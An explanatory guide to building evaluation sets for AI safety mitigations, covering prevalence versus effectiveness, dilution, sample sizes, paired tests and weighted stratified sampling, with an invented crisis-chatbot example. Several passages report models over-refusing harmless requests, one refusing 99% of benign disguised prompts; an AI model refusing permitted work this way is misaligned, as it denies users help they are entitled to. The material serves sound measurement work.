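# Designing evaluation sets that test the behavior a safety mitigation targets

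## Two questions an evaluation of a mitigation can answer

A safety mitigation is a change to an AI model, or to the product around it, meant to make a particular harmful behavior rarer. Examples of such behavior are giving instructions for self-harm, confirming a user's delusions, and helping to plan a violent crime. The change might be further training, a new system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts), or a separate program that monitors the conversation and intervenes. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses all three for conversations about suicide. Its separate program is a classifier, a small model that scans for signs of crisis and displays a banner with helplines.

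To find out whether a mitigation works, evaluators compare a version of the model that has it with a version that lacks it. Both versions answer the same collection of prompts, the evaluation set. A judge, who may be a person but is more often another language model with grading instructions, marks as a failure every reply that shows the target behavior, meaning the behavior that the mitigation is supposed to reduce. The failure rate is the share of replies marked in this way, and the gap between the two versions' rates is the measured effect. (Judges make mistakes, which matter a great deal when failures are rare.)

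Evaluators can do this with a fixed set of prompts before release (offline evaluation) or with replies to real users (online measurement). OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the model, gives results from both for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. On fixed prompts that could elicit a bad response, the sycophancy score fell 64%, from 0.145 for the older GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In a random sample of replies from an early live comparison, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

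Those figures happen to be close, but they need not be, because they answer different questions. The first is whether the mitigation works where the target behavior occurs, for example, how much less often the chatbot's reply goes wrong when a person in crisis writes to it. The second is how much harm remains in the population, meaning all the conversations the evaluator makes a claim about, usually a product's real use over a stated period. The failure rate in the population is called the prevalence.

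Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They write that developers have used one kind of test both to stress a model in very rare situations and to learn how often it will misbehave in use. They consider the usual hard or hand-made prompts crucial for stress-testing but a poor guide to that frequency.

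The two questions require different mixes of prompts. Measuring whether a crisis safeguard works requires many prompts from people in crisis, regardless of how many other users ask for recipes. Measuring prevalence also requires the recipe requests, in the proportion in which they occur. If the sample departs from that proportion, the evaluator needs a record of how far so that they can correct for it with weights.

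Benign prompts, on which the target behavior almost never occurs with or without the mitigation, are still useful for checking whether the mitigation has made the model worse at ordinary work. One such side effect is over-refusal, in which the model refuses or needlessly hedges a harmless request. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, a guide for researchers seeking grants, Anthropic asks for measurements of both harm and over-refusal and lists the absence of either as a common fault. When OpenAI added "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognize risk that becomes clear only over time, it also compared everyday chats with and without them and found no meaningful user preference either way. This comparison checked for side effects and did not measure whether the summaries help a person at risk.

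### An invented example

Suppose a company adds a safeguard meant to improve a chatbot's replies to people in crisis. It divides its traffic into three strata, or groups of prompts it treats separately: benign, elevated risk and high risk. The figures in the table are all invented and serve as the running example.

| Stratum | Share of traffic | Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Failures before, per 100,000 replies overall | Failures after, per 100,000 replies overall |
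|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Benign | 98% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Elevated risk | 1.9% | 1% | 0.4% | 19.0 | 7.6 |
| High risk | 0.1% | 20% | 8% | 20.0 | 8.0 |
| All traffic | 100% | 0.0488% | 0.0254% | 48.8 | 25.4 |

The bottom row follows from the others. Prevalence is the sum, over the strata, of each stratum's share of traffic multiplied by its failure rate. Before the change:

0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.019 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.20 = 0.000488

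That is 48.8 failures per 100,000 replies. With the rates from after the change, the same sum gives 25.4.

The safeguard removes 60% of failures in both risky strata, yet prevalence falls by only 48% because the safeguard does not reduce the 9.8 failures in benign traffic. Those make up a fifth of all failures before the change and nearly two fifths after it. Both percentages are correct, but if a company published either one without saying which replies it had counted, readers would not know what it measured.

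An evaluation set made only of high-risk prompts would show failures falling from 20% to 8%. That result is a good measure of whether the safeguard works for the people who most need it, but using 8% as the failure rate for the whole product would overstate the remaining rate by a factor of about 300. A random sample of 1,000 replies would represent the whole product but contain too few failures to detect the change. It would contain, on average, 0.5 failures before the change and 0.25 after, so the most likely result is no failures in either version. A power calculation gives the sample size needed to detect such a difference.

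The percentages above are relative reductions, which express the change as a share of the starting rate. An absolute reduction is the difference between the two rates. It is 12 percentage points in the high-risk stratum, 0.6 of a point in the elevated-risk stratum, and 23.4 failures per 100,000 replies in the population. Two changes of the same relative size can therefore involve very different numbers of failures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that, compared with the previous model, disallowed sexual content would rise by 40% and disallowed replies on mental health would fall by roughly 40%. The forecast rise was from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, or about 20 more failures per 100,000, and the forecast fall was from 0.03% to 0.02%, or about 10 fewer. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs both the relative figure, which describes how strongly the change acts, and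 the absolute figure, which describes how many replies it alters.

### A rate needs a population

In the invented example, a change in traffic would change prevalence even if the model behaved exactly as before. If the company offered the same chatbot as a companion app, where 9% of traffic carried elevated risk and 1% high risk, prevalence without the safeguard would be 299 per 100,000, six times as high as in the original example. The safeguard would reduce it by 58%, to 125 per 100,000.

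Real results differ just as widely. On a set of difficult sexual-content prompts, OpenAI scored the largest GPT-5.6 model at 0.948, meaning about 5.2% of its replies broke the rules. The forecast for ordinary use was 0.07%, more than seventy times lower. Both figures describe the model alone, without the outer safeguards of the finished product. The forecast also covers only part of ChatGPT use, because it is based on conversations with the previous model from users who let the company use their data, and it excludes multimodal conversations (those with images, for instance). OpenAI warns in the same card that error rates on the difficult prompts do not represent average traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar warning about the tests for users under 18.

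The choice of prompts can also change how large an improvement looks. Anthropic tested its models on suicide and self-harm with single messages that carried clear risk, longer written scenarios, and real conversations that had already become worrying, which the model had to continue. From Claude Opus 4.1 to the newer Opus 4.5, the rate of appropriate responses rose from 97.2% to 98.6% on the single messages, from 56% to 86% in the scenarios, and from 36% to 91% in the continued conversations. Inappropriate responses thus fell by half, about two thirds, and 86%, respectively. No single one of these figures measures the overall improvement between the two models. The continued conversations, for example, came from older Claude models, so they test whether a newer model can recover from a bad start and don't show how it would have handled the conversation from the beginning.

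The same failures can yield two rates. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental-health support chatbot whose maker employs several of the researchers. They found three mentions of self-injury risk that had not led to an offer of crisis resources. That is 0.015% of all the conversations, or 0.38% of those that a model judge had flagged for possible suicide or self-injury content. The first rate is closer to a prevalence, and the second is closer to a measure of how well the safeguards work where they are needed. Both are best read as lower bounds, because clinicians reviewed only conversations that the judge had flagged and the product's own classifier had missed.

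### Replies, conversations and users

A rate also depends on what the evaluator counts. If one of the twenty replies in a conversation is a failure, the failure rate is 5% by reply but 100% by conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) uses more than one scoring method. Its standard tests score only the last reply of a fixed conversation, while its tests with a simulated user score every reply as the conversation unfolds. A model that goes wrong halfway through and then corrects itself could pass the first kind of test but lose marks on the second.

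Counting by user often gives a higher figure than counting by message. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For suicide, the estimates were 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, even though the user figure covered only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also included implicit signs. These estimates measure signs of difficulty in users rather than bad replies, but counting by user affects failure rates in the same way.

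Suppose 1,000 people send 40 messages each in a week, and two of them each send five messages that show signs of crisis. The rate per message is 10 out of 40,000, or 0.025%, while the rate per user is two out of 1,000, or 0.2%. The rate per user is eight times higher because people send an average of 40 messages each, while affected people send an average of five that show signs of crisis. If affected people sent more than 40 such messages each, the rate per message would be higher. A rate per user must also specify a time period, since more people will have at least one bad week in a year than in any given week. The running example counts replies, so its 25.4 per 100,000 cannot be read as the share of people who receive a harmful reply.

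### Where the prompts come from

Evaluators have three ways to obtain prompts: they can draw them at random from real traffic, select them from real traffic, or write them.

Williams and colleagues drew user messages uniformly at random from past ChatGPT conversations, kept each conversation up to that message, and had the new model write the next reply. A judge then looked for failures. This method is useful because the failure rate in the sample is itself an estimate of prevalence, at least for the traffic sampled. It is weaker for rare behaviors. OpenAI says in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, that its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

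Selected traffic consists of real conversations that someone has picked out, often because a model handled them badly. OpenAI's "challenging prompts" are an example. Such a set preserves the way real users write and provides many failures to study. But selecting for past failures fills the set with the old model's weak spots and may include few of the new model's, so a comparison between the two can overstate the new model's improvement.

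Written prompts let evaluators test situations that are rare in their traffic, or test them when they have no traffic to search. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, ran more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and simulated users showing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Most models too readily helped with tasks such as farewell notes when the user's distress should have been apparent. An outside group could hardly have collected that many real cases.

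Evaluators who write prompts can't be sure that real people behave like the script. Transluce tried to narrow this gap by using anonymized patterns of real use from OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) measured the gap by comparing about 1,000 real conversations with ones in which seven kinds of simulated user pursued the same tasks. Real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average, while the six simulators that were general-purpose models told to play a user wrote between 309 and 2,102. Simulated users also tended to volunteer more about themselves and give more praise. This makes them easier to deal with than real people, and Liu and colleagues conclude that tests built on them may be too optimistic. However, their study covered only ordinary tasks. When evaluators instruct a simulated user to be adversarial, as OpenAI does in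 its mental-health tests, the results could just as easily be too pessimistic.

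## How benign prompts shrink a measured effect

Adding benign prompts to an evaluation set brings the failure rates of the two versions closer together, even though neither version has changed. This effect is called dilution, and its size can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

Let the effect be the failure rate before the mitigation minus the failure rate after it. If both versions face the same mix of prompts, the effect on the whole set is the sum, over the strata, of each stratum's share of the set multiplied by the effect in that stratum:

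overall effect = share₁ × effect₁ + share₂ × effect₂ + ...

This follows from the sum for prevalence. Each version's overall rate is an average of its stratum rates, weighted by share, so subtracting one from the other leaves the same weighted average of the differences. For the benign, elevated-risk and high-risk traffic of the running example:

0.98 × 0 + 0.019 × 0.006 + 0.001 × 0.12 = 0.000234

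The safeguard prevents 23.4 failures per 100,000 replies. Just over half of that reduction comes from high-risk prompts, which are one in a thousand, and none comes from benign prompts, which have 98% of the weight in the average.

The absolute difference therefore always shrinks as the benign share grows, but the relative reduction may not. Suppose 100 high-risk prompts produce 20 failures before the safeguard and 8 after. Adding 900 benign prompts on which neither version fails lowers the failure rates to 2% and 0.8%. The absolute difference drops from 12 percentage points to 1.2, but the relative reduction is still 60%. If both versions instead fail on 2% of the benign prompts, each has 18 more failures, the totals become 38 and 26, and the relative reduction falls to 32%.

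The overall relative reduction is an average of the reductions in the strata, weighted by each stratum's share of the original failures. In the running example, this weighting lowered the measured reduction from 60% to 48%. A judge that wrongly marks harmless replies as failures dilutes the result in the same way. Companies that run website experiments often limit dilution by analyzing only the users a change could have affected, which they call triggered analysis.

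In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 published test sets, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) propose a similar calculation for a single category of harm. They multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the category's share of real traffic. On one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts and 84.8% of sexual-content prompts. The two topics made up 0.05% and 5.93% of a collection of real conversations. The formula therefore gives about 1 failure per 100,000 requests for self-harm and about 900 for sexual content, although the paper's table lists 120 for sexual content, which does not match its formula. The calculation assumes that the model fails as often on real requests as on the benchmark, but benchmark prompts are often harder than the average real request on the same topic.

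### How many prompts a comparison needs

On a random set of 1,000 prompts from the invented traffic, each version fails less than once on average, and more than a third of such sets contain no high-risk prompts. If each version answered its own random set, the two would tie more than half the time, usually with no failures, and the version with the safeguard would have more failures about one time in seven.

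Ordinary error bars can hide this problem because the usual formula for the standard error of a rate, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives zero when the evaluator has seen no failures, as if the rate were known exactly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for small sets. With no failures in 1,000 replies, the 95% Wilson interval runs from zero to 0.38%, and that upper limit is nearly eight times the true rate before the safeguard.

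Power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for the number of prompts that a comparison of two models needs. When each version answers its own random sample, once per prompt, it reduces to the textbook formula for two proportions:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

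In this formula, n is the number of prompts per version, and p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates before and after the mitigation. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% risk of declaring a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 to 80% power. The bracket measures the noise in the two rates. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, an effect half as large needs about four times as many prompts.

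| Evaluation set | Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Prompts per version | High-risk prompts among them |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High-risk only | 20% | 8% | 128 | 128 |
| Half high-risk, half benign | 10% | 4% | about 280 | about 140 |
| One tenth high-risk, the rest benign | 2% | 0.8% | about 1,500 | about 150 |
| Elevated-risk only | 1% | 0.4% | about 3,000 | 0 |
| Random traffic | 0.0488% | 0.0254% | about 106,000 | about 106 |

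The last column shows where the information comes from. The number of high-risk prompts barely changes across the first three sets, and the benign prompts make the sets larger while adding almost no information. The random sample needs 106,000 prompts to include about 106 high-risk and 2,000 elevated-risk ones.

When failures are rare, a study's ability to detect a reduction depends more on the number of failures than on the number of prompts. The old version must produce about 30 failures for the study to detect a 60% reduction, and about 52 for it to detect the 48% reduction in random traffic. Evaluators can quickly check a planned study by multiplying the number of prompts by the old version's expected failure rate and seeing whether the result is about 30 or more.

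A concentrated set can still be too small. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, found that common sets of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that researchers sometimes use as few as 40 of them. If a model fails on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for its failure rate runs from about 42% to 58%. An evaluator could detect the invented safeguard's fall from 20% to 8% with a set of that size, but would need about 1,445 high-risk prompts per version to detect a fall from 20% to 16%.

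### Giving both versions the same prompts

Evaluators can often use fewer prompts with paired testing, which means giving both versions the same prompts and comparing their replies to each one. This removes the noise that arises when one version happens to get harder prompts than the other.

Suppose both versions answer the same 200 high-risk prompts. The old version fails on 40 and the new one on 16, and 12 of these prompts defeat both. The old version alone then fails on 28 prompts, and the new version alone on 4. The other 156 cause no failure in either. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, uses only the 28 and the 4, because *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains that pairs on which both sides agree carry no information about a difference. With b and c for the two counts, the test statistic is

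(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (24 − 1)² / 32 = 16.5

A statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If the evaluator adds 10,000 benign prompts that both versions handle well, the measured difference falls from 12 percentage points to 0.24, but the statistic is still 16.5, so the evidence for a difference is just as strong.

When the versions differ on only a few prompts, an exact form of the test is safer. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 tasks, where a new method fixes eight and breaks one. If each of those nine were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as eight to one would occur 3.9% of the time. That probability would be the same with 20,000 tasks if the other 19,991 each had the same result under both methods.

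Pairing, which means testing the model with and without the safeguard on the same prompts, reduces the number of prompts needed. The size of the reduction depends on how much the two versions' failures overlap. In the ideal case, the safeguard removes failures without causing new ones, and each version always answers a given prompt the same way. Six prompts on which the results differ would then be enough for statistical significance. For an 80% chance of finding six, an evaluator would need 65 high-risk prompts instead of the 128 needed without pairing, or about 34,000 random prompts instead of 106,000. Pairing is therefore well worth doing, but it does not make a small random sample adequate.

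In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) shows that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models at about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 percentage points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. A paired comparison lowers this to 8 points, or to between 2 and 4 if many answers to each problem are also averaged. These figures come from tests of correctness, and Wang leaves open whether other kinds of test behave the same way.

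### Repeated replies and related prompts

Averaging over several replies per prompt helps because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that, depending on the model, 12–24% of harmful prompts drew both refusals and compliance over five runs at temperature 1 (temperature controls how random replies are). Even at temperature 0, where replies should hardly vary, the figure was 5–12%, part of it due to an inconsistent judge. With one reply per prompt, the two versions will therefore differ on some prompts by chance. These differences are equally likely to favor either version, so they don't bias McNemar's test, but they make a real effect harder to detect.

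In an example by Miller with 198 questions, raising the number of answers per question from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. The gain levels off because extra answers reduce the noise in the model's answers but not the noise from the choice of questions. With a thousand replies to one message from a person in crisis, an evaluator could estimate the failure rate for that message very precisely but would still know little about how the model treats anyone else. Counting those replies as a thousand independent results would make the error bars far too narrow. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, since that changes the behavior under study.

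Prompts that resemble one another cause a similar problem. Someone who writes crisis prompts may start with ten scenarios and vary the wording and the person's name and age. Qiu (2026) measured the effect in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, using mathematics problems made from templates. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, the standard deviation of the model's score across draws of problems was 2.7 percentage points. When the 100 problems came from 10 templates with ten variants each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and the ordinary 95% error bars contained the true score only 51% of the time.

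Survey statisticians describe this loss with the design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of prompts from each source, and ρ (the intraclass correlation) measures how alike the results within a source are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Qiu's templates had a ρ of about 0.74. With ten variants each, the design effect is 7.7, so 100 problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones. With the same ρ and ten prompts per source, the invented company would need about 980 crisis prompts instead of 128. Software tasks grouped by project had a ρ of only 0.037. At that value, the company would need about 171 prompts.

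Evaluators can estimate ρ from a pilot or from earlier results. In Qiu's tests, pilot data on 15 questions predicted the growth in the standard deviation almost exactly in the median case and to within about 16% in nearly all cases. When evaluators compare two versions, the relevant ρ is that of the differences between them. This ρ may be smaller if the safeguard helps about equally in every scenario.

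The remedy is to treat the scenario as the unit of analysis. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this by resampling whole questions instead of individual paraphrases to estimate uncertainty. Resampling this way works poorly when there are very few scenarios, so writing new ones is usually a better use of time than writing more variants. Teams that test several versions of a safeguard at once must also account for the number of comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the paired and grouped analysis to that case.

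### Prompts that are too easy or too hard

Removing the benign prompts does not guarantee a useful set. The effect is zero for requests so blatant that both versions always refuse them, and for prompts so well crafted that both versions always fail. In the sum over strata, both kinds act exactly like benign prompts. Prompts that always cause failures also dilute the relative reduction, because they add equally to both failure totals. Adding 50 of them to the 100 high-risk prompts above would change the totals from 20 and 8 to 70 and 58, and the reduction from 60% to 17%.

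*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) includes examples of rates at both 100% and 0%. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 18 flawed problems of one type under two different prompts, and flagged none of the 18 valid ones under either. The measured difference between prompts was zero in both cases, with a 95% interval from −18 to +18 percentage points. A result like this describes the problems tested, but it is weak evidence that changing the prompt has no effect on others.

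As models improve, they often come to pass nearly all of a safety test. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, found that 67 of 77 models scored above 95% on a well-known set of hostile conversations. With GPT-5, OpenAI decided that its standard test of disallowed content no longer usefully measured small improvements, and built its set of challenging prompts to replace it. The older tests can still detect a change that makes a model much worse.

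Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, can identify the useful prompts. In its common two-parameter form, a prompt's information is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of passing. A prompt that a model fails half the time is therefore about 25 times as informative as one it fails 1% of the time, provided that both separate safe models from unsafe ones equally sharply. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied the theory to 192 models and eight safety benchmarks. They found that about ten well-chosen prompts could stand in for several of the full sets.

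That finding is about scoring and ranking models. Testing a mitigation on a handful of prompts is risky because a single reply to each is noisy, as Wang points out. The prompts that best separate existing models also may not be the ones a new safeguard affects.

### What benign prompts are needed for

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test made only of harmful prompts. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) documents this problem for requests in disguised text, such as words whose letters have been swapped for lookalikes. One model refused 99% of benign requests written this way, and another refused 30%. The harmful requests alone could not show whether a model had recognized the harm or was only reacting to the odd spelling.

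Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models that did well on two major tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless ones, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A mitigation that raises scores on the refusal tests may therefore only make the model refuse more often, whether or not a request is harmful.

In a product with mostly benign traffic, even a small rise in strictness affects many people. Suppose the invented safeguard causes over-refusal in 0.5% of benign conversations, counting one reply per conversation. Of every 100,000 replies, 98,000 are in benign conversations, so the safeguard causes 490 needless refusals and prevents 23.4 failures. That is about 21 needless refusals for each failure prevented. The number of needless refusals would equal the number of failures prevented if the over-refusal rate were 0.024%.

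Real rates are about this size. *Section 8*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists over-refusal rates of 0.06%, 0.41% and 0.71% for three Claude models on test prompts. Some safeguards affect a much larger share of requests. When a request triggered Claude Fable 5's safeguards, a weaker model handled it instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in a general test of economically useful work, mostly on science questions.

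Benign prompts need their own sample-size calculation, because over-refusal is also fairly rare. To detect a rise in over-refusal from 0.4% to 0.9%, an evaluator would need about 4,050 benign prompts per version, over 30 times the number of high-risk prompts that the main comparison requires. Beyer and colleagues recommend prompts that are clearly harmless but likely to mislead a model, such as a question about how to stab a balloon. These prompts reveal over-refusal efficiently, but the evaluator needs ordinary traffic to measure how often users encounter it.

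Evaluations should report failures and over-refusals separately. A single score for the share of good replies would rate the invented safeguard as harmful, since it causes 490 over-refusals and prevents only 23.4 failures. That score would treat a needless helpline message as equal to help with a suicide note. The safeguard is worth having if preventing one failure is worth more than 21 over-refusals, but no test can settle that value judgment. Anyone who reports only a combined score makes the judgment without telling the reader. Most published tests offer little help in making it, since only 36 of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguished between more and less severe harm.

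Reporting separate figures for malicious and benign prompts also shows trade-offs that an average would hide. Anthropic reports that, in cybersecurity-related coding tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Readers could reasonably disagree about whether that was an improvement, and they would need both rates to decide.

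## How to oversample risky prompts and still estimate the true rate

Evaluators can use one study to measure both how well a mitigation works and how much harm remains. They can oversample risky prompts, which means including a larger share of them than occurs in real use, and correct for the excess when they calculate prevalence. Survey statisticians developed this method in the first half of the twentieth century to study people, farms and businesses. It depends on probability sampling, in which the evaluator selects items at random and knows each item's chance of selection.

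Suppose the invented company's chatbot produced 10 million replies in the month before the safeguard: 9.8 million benign, 190,000 elevated-risk and 10,000 high-risk. The company can afford to label 10,000 of them, and it picks 3,333 at random from each stratum. This samples one in 3 high-risk replies, one in 57 elevated-risk replies and one in 2,940 benign replies. The numbers 3, 57 and 2,940 are the sampling weights. A sampled reply's weight is the number of replies in the population that it represents, which is the inverse of its chance of being sampled.

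At the failure rates in the running example, the company would find about 667 failures among the high-risk replies, 33 among the elevated-risk ones and, on average, a third of a failure among the benign ones. Multiplying each count by its weight gives an estimate for the whole month:

667 × 3 + 33.3 × 57 + 0.333 × 2,940 ≈ 2,000 + 1,900 + 980 = 4,880

The weighted estimate is 48.8 failures per 100,000 replies, which is the true prevalence. Without the weights, the company would see 700 failures in 10,000 replies and report a rate of 7.0%, about 140 times the true rate.

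### Why weighting is right on average

Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, gave their names to the general form of this calculation:

estimated total = sum, over the sampled items, of yᵢ / πᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 if reply i is a failure and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the reply's chance of entering the sample. Dividing the total by the number of replies in the population gives the prevalence. Montaquila and Kalton prove in *Sampling from Finite Populations* that the estimate is unbiased. A reply adds yᵢ/πᵢ to the sum with probability πᵢ and adds nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is πᵢ × yᵢ/πᵢ = yᵢ. Since this holds for every reply, the average of the sum over all possible samples is the true total. The estimate from any single sample can still be far off.

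A slightly different estimator applies when the same item can enter the sample more than once. Rao (2005), in *Interplay Between Sample Survey Theory and Practice*, traces it to work in 1943 by Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz at the US Census Bureau, who chose areas with probability proportional to their size. If pᵢ is the chance of picking item i on any one draw, and there are n draws, the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator is:

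estimated total = (1/n) × sum, over the draws, of yᵢ / pᵢ

The average value of yᵢ/pᵢ on a single draw is p₁ × y₁/p₁ + p₂ × y₂/p₂ + ..., which is again the true total. Each draw therefore gives an unbiased estimate, and the formula averages n of them. This form is convenient when every reply has its own probability, for example one based on a classifier's risk score.

When evaluators draw at random within each stratum, the Horvitz-Thompson formula reduces to the one that Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, had already studied:

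estimated prevalence = W₁ × f₁/n₁ + W₂ × f₂/n₂ + W₃ × f₃/n₃

W is a stratum's share of traffic, n is the number of labels spent on it, and f is the number of failures found there. Each f/n is an unbiased estimate of the stratum's failure rate, and the shares are known constants, so the sum of W × f/n across strata is an unbiased estimate of the overall failure rate. Neyman stressed that this requires no assumption about what the population is like. The sample only has to include at least one item from every stratum.

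All three formulas require every item to have a known, nonzero chance of being sampled. Weighting can't correct for replies that could never have been sampled, because nothing in the sample represents them. Aronow and Samii point out in *Variance estimation for the Horvitz-Thompson estimator* that totals can't be estimated without bias when a design breaks this requirement.

Estimating the rate for all traffic requires every conversation to have some chance of selection, and chatbot logs often don't meet this requirement. Some users do not let the company use their data, some delete their conversations, and some send images that the evaluation pipeline cannot handle. An evaluator can deal with these gaps by narrowing the claim. If conversations with images cannot be selected, the estimate is valid only for text conversations, and the report should give the share of traffic left out.

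### How to divide the labels

Unbiasedness does not settle how many labels each stratum should get, since the weights correct for any division that leaves no stratum empty. The division affects precision, through the variance of the estimate:

variance = sum, over the strata, of W² × p(1 − p) / n

In this formula, p is the stratum's failure rate. The square root of the variance is the standard error, and dividing that by the true prevalence gives the relative standard error, which makes designs easy to compare. A simple random sample of 10,000 replies from the invented traffic contains about five failures and has a relative standard error of 45%. Sampling the strata in proportion to their size only lowers it to 43%, while drawing a third of the sample from each stratum lowers it to 35%.

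Neyman showed that the variance is smallest when each stratum's labels are proportional to its size multiplied by its spread. (Rao notes that Tschuprow had proved the same result in 1923.) The spread is the standard deviation of individual results, which for failures is √(p(1 − p)). The products for the three strata are:

- benign: 0.98 × 0.0100 = 0.00980
- elevated risk: 0.019 × 0.0995 = 0.00189
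- high risk: 0.001 × 0.4 = 0.00040

Dividing 10,000 labels in these proportions gives about 8,106 to benign replies, 1,564 to elevated-risk replies and 331 to high-risk replies, and lowers the relative standard error to 25%. High-risk replies get 33 times as many labels as they would if labels were allocated by share of traffic, but benign replies, which almost never fail, still get four fifths of the labels.

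Splitting the labels equally among the three strata would find about 700 failures, while Neyman's allocation would find only 83. But the number of failures is a poor guide to the precision of a weighted estimate, even though it is a good guide to the power of a simple comparison. With the equal split, 96% of the variance comes from the benign stratum, where a single failure adds 29 per 100,000 to the estimate. Labeling more high-risk replies therefore does little to make the overall estimate more precise.

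Even the best allocation leaves a relative standard error of 25%, which corresponds to a wide 95% interval, from about 25 to 73 failures per 100,000. To reduce the error to 10%, the company would need about 61,000 labels with Neyman's allocation or 205,000 with simple random sampling.

To use Neyman's allocation, evaluators need estimates of the failure rates before they run the study that will measure them. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, consider it generally infeasible for monitoring deployed models, because estimating the spread in each stratum would itself take many labels. The problem is milder for rare failures because the spread is roughly the square root of the failure rate, so a fourfold error in the rate is only a twofold error in the spread. If the company guessed a benign failure rate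 four times too low, it would give the benign stratum 6,815 labels instead of 8,106, and the relative standard error would rise from 25% to 26%. Results for an earlier version of the model are usually good enough for planning.

A guess of zero, however, would lead the formula to give the benign stratum no labels, and the study would miss a fifth of all failures. Neyman considered a similar omission in a survey of Polish workers, where workers might make up 60% of the people in one kind of district and only 5% in another. He advised against making it a rule to skip the districts with few workers, because together they could hold as many workers as the others, and the workers' families there might live quite differently. Skipping benign traffic carries the same two risks, because its failures can add up and may be of a kind that nobody has thought to look for.

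### What a small benign sample does to the estimate

Suppose the company cares mostly about people in crisis and labels only 100 benign replies, with 4,950 in each of the risky strata. In 99 studies out of 100, the benign sample contains no failures, and the estimate is near 39 per 100,000, which is the contribution of the risky strata alone. In the remaining study, one benign failure represents 1% of benign traffic and adds 0.98 percentage points, or 980 per 100,000, which is 20 times the true total. The formula is still unbiased, since the estimates average 48.8 per 100,000 over many studies, but no single study would produce a figure close to that.

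The more common outcome is also the more misleading, because with no benign failures the usual standard error for that stratum is zero. The company would publish 39 per 100,000 with narrow error bars. What it has really learned about benign traffic is an upper limit. If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a value close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. (It is a one-sided limit, and therefore a little lower than the upper end of a two-sided Wilson interval.)

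For 100 benign replies, the limit is 3%, so benign traffic could contribute up to 2,940 failures per 100,000 replies. That is 60 times the true rate from all traffic. With the 8,106 benign labels that Neyman's allocation assigns, the limit falls to 0.037%, or 36 failures per 100,000 replies. Even that sample has a 44% chance of containing no benign failures. If it contains none, the report should give about 39 failures per 100,000 from the risky strata, with their own interval, plus 0 to 36 from benign traffic.

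Evaluators often summarize the cost of uneven weights with the effective sample size, the size of the simple random sample that would be equally precise. The usual formula comes from Leslie Kish:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

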